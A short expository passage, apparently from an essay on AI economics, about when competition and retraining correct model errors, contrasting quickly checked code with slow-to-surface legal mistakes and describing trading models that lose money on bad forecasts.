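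Competition narrows the difference most where users can quickly notice errors and easily switch products. Programmers usually find out within hours whether code works, but someone who gets an answer based on a repealed law may not find out for years, and until then has no reason to switch. Switching also helps little if rival models make the same mistake, as models from different companies often did in *Humanity's First Exam*.

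A model that trades with its owner's money is subject to both forces. If its forecasts go wrong, its losses leave it less money to trade with, even if the owner never checks the results. Retraining may repair the forecasts before the money runs out. But a model can be up to date and still earn less each year, as the weekly retuning of Google's TimesFM illustrated.
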